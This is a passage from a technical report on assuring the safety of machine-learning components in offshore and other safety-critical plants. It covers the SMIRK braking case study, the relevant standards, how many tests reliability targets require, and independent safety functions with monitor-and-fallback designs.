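f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε

Software searches for an image that breaks this rule. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the range. If it finds one, engineers can study the counterexample. However, ε is hard to relate to conditions on the plant. As Hawkins and colleagues say, knowing that a model tolerates a change of 0.06 in each pixel of one image tells engineers little about how it performs in rain.

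Proofs are more useful when the inputs have a plain physical meaning. Researchers have proved that a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions gives no inconsistent alerts within certain regions. Similar proofs might work for a small model that infers leaks from a few pressure readings, because engineers can specify the rate of pressure loss that must always trigger an alarm. They cannot write a similar rule for what a leak looks like in fog. Winther and Fredriksen also judged in 2025 that formal verification of networks with many parameters was not yet practical.

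### Deployment and the table of claims

In the final stage, the company claims that the whole system meets its safety requirements with the model installed and will continue to meet them in use. It tests the system in realistic scenarios and keeps a log of the errors it expects from the model, with the system's response to each. It can also run the camera alongside the existing detectors for some months without letting anyone act on its alerts. Simulators are a frequent weak point because they tend to leave out sensor noise such as reflections. Unmonitored assumptions are another. If the case holds only in daylight, for example, the company needs a way to detect nightfall.

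The next table applies these stages to the ways learned components fail. A company would replace the general claims with figures for its own plant.

| Failure | Claim that answers it | Possible evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leave out important conditions | The data cover every condition that matters to a hazard | Counts of examples for each combination of conditions | Conditions that nobody listed |
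| Wrong labels | Labels match what happened on the plant | Staged releases with recorded start times; a second, independent labelling | Mistakes that all the labellers share |
| Overfitting | The model meets its requirements on equipment it has never met | Results from sites kept out of development | Results at sites unlike any of those |
| Distribution shift | The model tolerates the stated range of conditions, and the system detects when it leaves that range | Tests with fog, blur and sensor faults; tests of the detection method | Changes that the testers did not imagine |
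| Wrong answers that look normal | Confidence scores fall when errors become more likely | Scores compared with results in each condition | Whether scores can be trusted in new conditions |
| Different outputs for the same input | The variation never makes the result unsafe | Many repeated runs on each test input | Rare outputs that did not occur in those runs |
| Two systems fail together | They share no important cause of failure | Records of where their data and sensor signals come from; tests of both on the same leaks | Common sources that a supplier has not disclosed |
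| Manipulated data | Nobody can alter the data or the model unnoticed | Access records, digital fingerprints of files, attempted attacks | Changes made before the records began |

### The SMIRK case

In 2022 a group of Swedish researchers and engineering companies published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that ran only in a simulator (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*). They believed it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

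SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a trained detector with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second trained model, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the image, reconstructs it and measures the difference. A large difference suggests that the object does not resemble the training data, and the system rejects it. Otherwise, the system checks the detection against a few written rules, for instance that a pedestrian must be on the ground, and brakes if it passes. The operating conditions were deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one upright pedestrian.

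The group identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which the driver could not counteract. The data came from eight simulated people and five simple shapes. Developers trained the models on three of the people and a cylinder. Engineers from a different company then tested them on a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, in 208,884 images. The main results were:

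| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses within 80 m: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the pedestrian detector exceeded the limit on false detections, although its developers had chosen the alarm threshold to meet that limit with a margin on their own data. Adding the anomaly detector cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

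Over all distances, the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker, probably because his work clothes did not resemble anything in the training data. The system missed him in 3.8 per cent of his images, up from 0.08 per cent. Because SMIRK's rejections were final, a single such image could have prevented the car from braking for him. He appeared in four of the later driving tests, and the car braked each time. A leak camera with a similar filter might discard the leaks that look least like earlier ones, which may be the ones the company most needs to find.

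The last row of the table reveals an inconsistency in the case. The requirement as the group first wrote it allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of runs, but the published results use a limit of 3 per cent. The full system's 2.3 per cent meets only the looser limit, so the conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements depends on which limit is correct. A reviewer could find this discrepancy only by comparing the requirements with the results line by line.

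The averages also masked worse results for pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The detector alone missed 16 per cent of them, and the full system missed 22 per cent. The group recorded this in its log of expected errors.

For the driving tests, the group selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings appeared together at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres a second and had barely slowed when it hit them. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. Similarly, a leak camera could raise every alert on time and still leave a platform's crew too little time to isolate the pipe.

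SMIRK shows that a team can complete all the stages and publish the result for others to examine. It provides little evidence about real roads, where a camera would see animals, signs and shadows. The simulated scenes contained only what the engineers had put there, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the group removed most of the information about who contributed what. An offshore dutyholder could not do that, because it has to show that verifiers were independent.

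Researchers have since applied the approach more widely. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a road-sign detector and discuss uses in healthcare, aerospace and the car industry. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists work on part of Baidu's Apollo driving software and offers outline arguments for models that turn images and written instructions into driving actions. An offshore company can borrow the structure of these cases, but they contain almost no results about gas, steam or salt spray.

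### What the technical standards require

A company that uses conventional equipment can often demonstrate safety by following an established standard. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that this is harder with AI because the methods for building a trained model are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend. A company that uses AI therefore has to demonstrate safety with other arguments. The institution found no generally agreed norms for good practice.

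The main international document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a company cannot claim to comply with it as it could with a standard.

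Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to change that. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is subtitled "Requirements". According to the British standards body BSI, the series keeps the scope of the earlier report and adds general points on how security threats can affect safety. It was still in preparation in spring 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April. A dutyholder should check whether the final texts have been published before citing them in a safety case.

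ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to road vehicles. It is closer to AMLAS than TR 5469 is, because it calls for a safety argument about the AI system and covers safety requirements, data, testing and operation. Offshore engineers can use it as a checklist, but it was written for the hazards and surroundings of a car.

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) is a recommended practice for any system that contains AI. The September 2023 edition was still current in June 2026. DNV starts from the whole system and pays particular attention to gaps in knowledge. In a presentation, DNV (2025) proposed frequent updating for systems that change and a modular approach where several organisations share responsibility. DNV (2026) adds that assuring such a system only once is not enough.

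Of the four, the DNV practice is probably the best starting point for an offshore dutyholder, with AMLAS used for the detailed claims about the model. None of them specifies how many leaks a company's camera may miss, so that figure still has to come from the plant's own hazard study.

### When the supplier will not disclose its training data

AMLAS works best when the company, or a supplier it can question, controlled the training. This is rarely true of a general-purpose model such as a large language model. Paterson and colleagues also say their method is mainly for traditional trained components and not for generative AI.

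Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined the customer's position through a fictional manufacturer that wants an advanced AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They concluded that customers would benefit from a component safety case, an argument and evidence about the model that a customer could build into its own case, but that developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply one. One challenge they considered was that switching off the agent would not remove its code from products the manufacturer had already shipped.

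Suppose a dutyholder wants to use a general-purpose model to draft instructions for isolating pumps before maintenance. Without access to the training data, the dutyholder cannot show that the model learned from correct procedures or from plants like its own. Tests on published procedures are also harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised those procedures in training. The dutyholder therefore needs to test the model on unpublished procedures from its own plant, preferably written after the model's training ended. It also cannot easily show that a second model would be an independent check, since both may have learned from the same documents.

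The dutyholder can respond by claiming less about the model. It could argue that no draft with a missing valve reaches the crew, rather than that the model drafts correct instructions. A conventional program could compare each draft with the plant's register of valves and reject any that were incomplete. The evidence would then concern the program and the register, both of which the dutyholder can inspect. Winther and Fredriksen recommend this kind of shift, which suits tasks whose answers simple software can check. No such program exists for a question such as whether a corroded pipe will last another year, so the company's own tests have to support the whole claim.

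A supplier that keeps its data secret could still state which version of the model it tested, for what uses, how often and in what ways the model failed, and when the training data end. It could also let an independent assessor examine the data in confidence. This evidence would support the dutyholder's own argument, though it would not prove the model safe on a particular platform.

If the supplier refuses, the dutyholder should record the refusal as an unresolved defeater against every claim that depends on the training data. A named manager must then decide whether the remaining evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues propose that the manager also list what they do not understand about the system and state whether it matters to the decision. The researchers have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

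## How much confidence testing can give

Once a dutyholder has set a target for how often its leak camera may miss a leak, it has to show that the camera meets that target. Testing is the most direct way to do so, and a short formula gives the number of tests required. That number is manageable for modest targets, but the strictest targets require more tests than anyone could run. The formula also rests on assumptions that learned components often break.

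### The number of tests

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only on demand, such as emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand.

Suppose a component fails on demand with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants a component as bad as p to have little chance of getting through, so for a confidence level C it sets

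(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

and takes logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 95 per cent and p at 0.01, n comes to 298.1, so the component must pass 299 tests without a single failure. Each tenfold reduction in p requires about ten times as many:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests needed to support the upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
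| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

A camera that is allowed to miss one leak in 20 would need only 59 tests. If engineers could stage ten gas releases a day, 299 tests would take a month, 2,995 would take ten months and 29,956 would take about eight years.

The 95 per cent means that a component with failure probability p would fail at least one of the tests 95 per cent of the time, not that the tested component has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure probability below p. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this kind of confidence measures how severely the tests challenge an unreliable system.

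A good component can also fail the test programme. One with a true failure probability of 0.0001 has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. The company may plan in advance to tolerate one failure, but it then needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support a failure probability of 0.01. It can't switch to that plan after seeing a failure.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the tests are independent samples of real operating conditions, the company leaves the component unchanged, and it can reliably tell when the component has failed.

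Staged leaks do not cover all real operating conditions, since it would be unsafe to stage one in a gale. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

Independence is even easier to lose. A camera that records 25 images a second produces 3,000 images of one leak in two minutes, which looks like enough to support a failure probability of 0.001. But images of one leak tend to succeed or fail together, which is also why voting over several images helps so little. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such clusters. If N images come in groups of m, and the results for any two images in a group have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth about as much as

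N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tests. Take 3,000 images from ten leaks, 300 of each, with a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives 3,000 / 270.1, or about 11 tests. Eleven passes support a failure probability of only about 0.24. Tests, like requirements, should therefore count leaks and not images.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests are correlated, a long run without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, if the assessor did not have enough confidence to begin with. In some cases a few failures left the assessor more confident than a perfect record would have. A possible explanation is that a perfect record may mean only that the tests kept repeating an easy situation, which scattered failures would make less likely. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments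 Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

Tests of different versions cannot be added together, because the component must stay unchanged throughout testing. Retraining can change a model's response to any image, including ones it used to get right, so strictly the test count restarts at zero after retraining.

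The third assumption is that the judge of each test recognises every failure. This is easy with a shutdown valve, since anyone can check whether it closed, but with a leak camera somebody has to establish whether gas was escaping. If the judge overlooks half of the camera's misses, 2,995 apparent passes support a failure probability of 0.002, not 0.001. Running more tests will not reveal errors that the judge and the camera share.

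Acting on an alert can also destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. If the crew isolates a pipe immediately, they may never find out whether it was leaking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a monitor that can brake a self-driving car. A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it, and their estimate depends on the model they use.

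### The 1993 arguments

Even if all the assumptions hold, testing cannot show that a system meets some reliability targets. Two pairs of researchers made this argument in 1993 about computers in aircraft, where the requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

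Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 10 billion hours before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because tests tend to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. Its total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures achieved by then after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

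Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli showed that ordinary testing could miss these joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would imply. A century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure. The same argument applies to two learned components that a company installs to check each other.

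Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure. That observer should give the program an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore need to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of surviving a billion more. A good record with the same development method adds little confidence. If all n previous projects succeeded, such an observer should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92 per cent after ten projects.

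A company can still support a SIL 2 figure with 299 sound tests despite these arguments. Butler and Finelli themselves allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 16 days. Offshore safety functions also act rarely, but a test with a physical gas release takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

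Littlewood and Strigini's later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), explains that the limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. It rejects the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 0.0001. It also criticises the users of IEC 61508 for still not agreeing on what reliability a company may claim after following the practices recommended for a given SIL. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

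Winther and Fredriksen apply the 1993 arguments to AI and expect statistical methods to be of limited value for assurance. This is a fair view for SIL 4 systems. For a camera that is allowed to miss one leak in 20, making the test leaks realistic is a bigger problem than running enough tests.

### Adding earlier evidence

A company usually knows something about a component before the final tests. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior belief and revises it as results come in. The usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend, and completes the prior as pessimistically as those beliefs allow. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits this method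 to Bishop and colleagues.

Suppose that earlier trials and a review of the training have made an assessor 90 per cent sure that a camera's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0001. The company wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most 0.001. In the most pessimistic case, a good camera fails with probability exactly 0.0001, and a bad one with a probability barely above 0.001, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. By a result that Salako and Muhammad give for runs without failures, the probability that the company's claim is true after n passes is at least

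(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The calculation that includes the assessor's prior belief reaches 95 per cent after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 under the simple formula. Its 95 per cent is the probability that the claim is true, given that prior belief, which is different from what the simple formula's 95 per cent means.

That belief reduces the number of tests needed. If the assessor were only 80 per cent sure at the start, the company would need 1,731 tests. At 50 per cent, it would need 3,270, more than under the simple formula.

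The 830 tests do not prove that the assessor's 90 per cent confidence was justified. Supporting a failure probability of 0.0001 by testing alone would take 29,956 tests, so that confidence has to come largely from other kinds of evidence, which provide little information about such small probabilities for a learned component. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are very improbable are often wrong. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, an assumption Salako and Muhammad call "only approximate, at best".

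They found that a single failure can reduce confidence to zero, and that no later run of successes can restore it. Suppose the camera misses a leak, and the assessor has assumed that no camera is perfect but has not said which errors a good one makes. The most pessimistic possibility is that good cameras raise false alarms but never miss leaks, so this camera must be a bad one. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for a minimum rate of each type of error.

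If the log recorded one failure but not its type, a finite number of further passes would restore confidence. Less detailed records can therefore lead to a more favourable conclusion, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A company should log missed leaks and false alarms separately from the first day.

### Staged deployment

A company can also make a smaller claim that covers only the next period of use instead of the component's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this argument for a new type of aircraft. At first, regulators need confidence only in six months of flying by a few aircraft. If they fly safely for that time, the experience supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet.

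Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how far safe operation in one stage can support confidence in the next. Suppose an assessor is 92 per cent sure that a simple shutdown program has no dangerous fault. If the program then handles ten demands without failure, the assessor can be about 95 per cent confident that it will handle the next 50. If the assessor had started only 50 per cent sure, the same ten demands would justify that confidence for only the next two.

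This method suits a learned component less well. Bishop and colleagues do not generally expect complex functions that depend heavily on machine learning to be free of faults. The assessor could start from a small failure probability instead of zero, but that works only for short periods. With a starting bound of 0.001, the assessor would still treat the component as failing once in a thousand demands after a million successes, unless further evidence justified a lower bound. The method also assumes that neither the component nor its conditions of use change, and one accident removes all the confidence gained from earlier successes.

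Evidence would accumulate slowly offshore. If ten platforms each have four sizeable leaks a year, the company would get 40 real tests a year and need about seven and a half years to reach 299. Until then, the existing gas detectors would have to be enough to protect the crew without the camera.

Some evidence may be reusable when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely through winter and will now drive in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and 80 per cent confidence that the car's failure probability is at most 0.0001 in each season. A thousand winter scenarios without failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether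 summer is more dangerous. An offshore company that had tested its camera in summer could not reuse the results for winter in this way, because winter conditions are likely to be worse.

### Simulation and targeted tests

Computers can generate 30,000 simulated leaks far sooner than engineers could stage them. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, but said the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the method of judging failures are reliable. Suppose 5 per cent of real leaks happen in conditions that a simulator does not reproduce, such as salt on the lens, and the camera misses a tenth of those. Its probability of missing a real leak is then at least 0.005, even if it passes a million simulated tests.

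Companies can also concentrate their tests on rare but difficult conditions. Suppose that 4 per cent of leaks happen in fog, and that a camera misses a quarter of those and none of the others. Its overall failure probability is 0.01, so the company would need 299 randomly chosen tests for a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If it tested only in fog, it would need 11. To estimate the overall failure probability, the company must then weight the results by the share of leaks that happen in fog.

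*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) turns this idea into a formal method for self-driving cars. The method builds scenarios from records of real driving and sorts them into five levels, from trivial risk to situations where no car could avoid a collision. Each passed test counts as evidence of safety in a group of similar situations. The group is smaller where the risk is higher, so dangerous situations need more tests. The method gives the minimum number of tests needed to reach a chosen level of confidence.

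The method's weak point is its assumption that a car which passes one test will also cope with similar situations. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini warned against assuming this of software, because specific, unobvious combinations of events cause it to fail. The warning also applies to image models, because tiny changes in an image can mislead them. A company that uses the method for a leak camera would need separate evidence that passing a test in one patch of fog helps predict how the camera will perform in the next.

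## Independent safety functions around the AI

When testing cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough to keep a plant safe, engineers can design the plant so that its safety depends on something else. The offshore industry already does this with ordinary control software, and Norway's rules are written on the assumption that such software will sometimes fail.

### Separating control from protection

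In a vessel that separates gas from oil, for example, a control system might adjust a valve to hold the pressure near 60 bar. A protection system, with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve, would stop the inflow if the pressure reached 80 bar. It responds to high pressure whatever the cause, so it would work just as well if a trained model had set the control valve wrongly.

Norway's regulations require this separation. Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system* requires the equipment that protects a process to work independently of other systems and provide two independent levels of safety, so that one fault cannot disable both. This equipment may exchange signals with the control system only if faults there cannot harm it. Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* applies the same rule to emergency shutdown. People in a manned control centre must also be able to bring the installation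 to a safe condition without relying on any programmable part.

*Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a May 2025 letter to companies from the regulator Havtil, confirms that fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must remain independent if a company builds AI into them. Barriers that include AI must also meet the same reliability and robustness requirements as other barriers. The letter doesn't forbid AI in these systems, but a company could not use one model both to run a compressor and to decide when to shut it down.

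HSE's *Control systems*, British guidance for onshore major-hazard sites, similarly calls for protection to be sufficiently independent of control. It classes a learning system that directly controls a process as "novel", which means the company must assess its risks adequately.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen use this separation to distinguish safe AI from the safe use of AI. Showing that the AI itself is safe requires access to its inner workings and may require restricting what it can learn, which could remove much of the benefit. To use AI safely, a company can treat it as a black box and make sure that its failures cannot cause an accident.

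An independent safety function can check every command from the AI before it reaches the plant, but it will reject any command it cannot verify as acceptable, including some that are better than a conventional controller's. Where the plant changes slowly enough, a monitor can instead watch the plant and intervene only when the plant approaches a limit. Winther and Fredriksen describe two designs of this kind for adding AI to an existing plant.

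#### AI control with a separate safety function

On the example vessel, a trained model would take over the control valve and the shutdown at 80 bar would stay. The company would also keep the old control logic and add a monitor. In each control cycle the monitor decides whether the model or the old logic controls the valve in the next one. It might hand control back to the old logic at 70 bar, to avoid a needless shutdown. The safety case needs two claims:

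- The existing safety function is adequately safe.
- Neither the model nor the monitor can interfere with it.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that, under IEC 61508, engineers can treat the learned component as having no safety role if the safety mechanism is sufficiently independent of it. The mechanism must then meet the integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed. Most of the evidence therefore concerns conventional equipment, which engineers know how to assess.

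#### AI control with a monitor and a fallback

Some plants have no separate safety function, because the control logic itself keeps them safe. Winther and Fredriksen would again keep the old logic and add a monitor, but the company must now show that:

- the monitor detects when the plant leaves defined bounds, and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe;
- the old logic can then keep the plant safe;
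- neither the model nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), researchers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, and engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use. The fallback can be much less capable than the model because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses, it only has to keep the system safe. On the vessel, it could hold the flow steady at an unprofitable rate.

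The switching point depends on how quickly the fallback works. Suppose the vessel becomes unsafe at 80 bar, the model's worst commands can raise the pressure by 0.5 bar a second, and the old logic needs 20 seconds to stop a rise. The pressure could climb another 10 bar after the handover, so the monitor must switch at 70 bar or below. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes the same limit for mobile robots. The uncertified controller can operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. A better fallback therefore lets the AI operate over a wider range of conditions.

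### How often the safety function has to act

Winther and Fredriksen argue that with a separate safety function, AI control is primarily a reliability problem. A bad command triggers a shutdown, which costs production but hurts nobody. This is true of a single bad command. Over many years, the result also depends on how often the safety function has to act:

accident frequency = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

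Suppose the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, and the old control system caused one demand in ten years. That gives 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the model causes two demands a year, the rate rises to 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years. Accidents become twenty times as frequent, even though the safety function is unchanged and both claims for this design still hold.

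The multiplication is less accurate when demands come more often than tests, because a hidden fault can then cause only one accident before someone finds it. If every failure were a hidden hardware fault and the crew tested the shutdown once a year, the increase would be about twelvefold.

HSE expects designers of the safety function to allow for control failures that could raise the demand rate. For an ordinary control system, it does not let a company claim better than one dangerous failure in about 11 years, which is close to Norway's limit. Nobody should assume that an untried model achieves even that. HSE also classes more than one demand a year as "high demand" and measures reliability in failures per hour in that case, so a SIL based on rare demands is no longer enough to show that the function is reliable. For rare demands, its rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as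 demands occur. Yearly tests would be enough for one demand in ten years, but two demands a year would require a test every 18 days.

The safety case therefore needs a third claim, that demands occur no more often than the designers assumed. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor can help limit them. If the model alone would cause two demands a year, the monitor has to prevent 95 per cent of them to restore the old rate. But then the safety case depends on the monitor, which they included only for reliability. Shutdowns also carry risks, since somebody has to restart the plant. The Piper Alpha disaster began after a pump tripped and the crew tried to start another.

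Even a correct count of demands may not be enough, because some are harder to handle than others. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. They saved five versions of a trained driver as its training progressed, and ran each through 2,400 trips with and without a conventional monitor that braked for obstacles. These are the results for two of the versions in traffic with extra vehicles:

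| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The later version was safer alone but crashed 18 per cent more often with the monitor, because more of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor handled badly. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and the researchers present the result as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often. On the vessel, a retrained model might cause fewer pressure rises but faster ones, which the shutdown valve is too slow to stop. The company cannot then multiply the new demand rate by the old failure probability. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that their designs would even let the AI keep learning in service, because the designs treat it as a black box. The experiment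 is a strong reason not to allow that without testing the AI and the safety function together again.

### Where these designs fail

Both designs need a way to detect danger that doesn't rely on the AI. Measuring pressure does this on the vessel, but when a crane's AI model wrongly judges a path to be clear, there is no abnormal pressure or temperature to detect before the load hits a pipe. Markussen and colleagues expect this detection problem to be the main obstacle to safe use of AI in many cases. They also point out that a manual override is not independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the model.

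A second perception system might notice the pipe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes monitors as simple as comparing a laser's distance measurement with a stereo camera's. A second copy of the crane's model would help much less because it would have the same design faults. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

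Another option is a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested such monitors on a system that helps aircraft land by camera. They caught many corrupted images, but the same sensitivity made them reject images that the model could handle. Fog was one of the conditions in which these rejections reduced availability the most. Offshore, a monitor like that might stop the crane on every foggy day. Keeping people and exposed gas pipes out of the crane's reach may be simpler. Markussen and colleagues say that restrictions of this kind are often the easiest way to protect people.

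Some operations have no safe state to switch to. A drilling rig may use dynamic positioning, in which computer-controlled thrusters hold it over the well, and if all the thrusters stop, the rig drifts. Ballasting, which keeps a floating rig level, also has no safe state. These operations usually need an independent control function that can take over, and a person or a system must detect the fault in time to start it. If that cannot reduce the risk enough, the main control function must meet the strict standards that apply to aircraft controls. Markussen and colleagues call this by far the most demanding strategy and say that few people in Norway have experience with it.

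The fallback can also be too slow. If the model's worst commands could raise the vessel's pressure by 2 bar a second instead of 0.5, the pressure would climb 40 bar during the 20 seconds that the old logic needs. The monitor would have to switch to the fallback at 40 bar, well below the normal working pressure of 60, so the model would never be in control. The company could limit how fast the model may move the valve, or install a faster fallback.

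### Shared sensors and proven monitors

A monitor that reads the same sensor as the model will miss any danger that the sensor conceals. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how much this matters. They consider a complex controller watched by a monitor so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never miss a danger however long it ran. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then at most

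M + F × P

Here M is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, F is the controller's own rate of dangerous failures, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Engineers can multiply F by P, even though joint failures usually make such a calculation invalid, because the monitor either has a flaw or doesn't, and a controller failure doesn't change that. The formula is also cautious, because it leaves out the dangers that an imperfect monitor does catch.

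If the controller fails dangerously twice a year and P is 0.001, the second term is 0.002. If the shared pressure sensor also sticks at a normal reading once in 100 years, M is 0.01 and the total is 0.012 a year, or one undetected failure in 83 years. The sensor accounts for five-sixths of that total, so a separate sensor would reduce it far more than a better monitor would.

Software can also create a shared weakness. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands. Another unit independently measured the low level, but the warning system ignored that measurement unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

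A monitor can also cause harm while working as specified. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and actually rolling that fast, so the software reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers should take the conditions to monitor from the safety case, and consider the harm from false alarms as well as from missed dangers.

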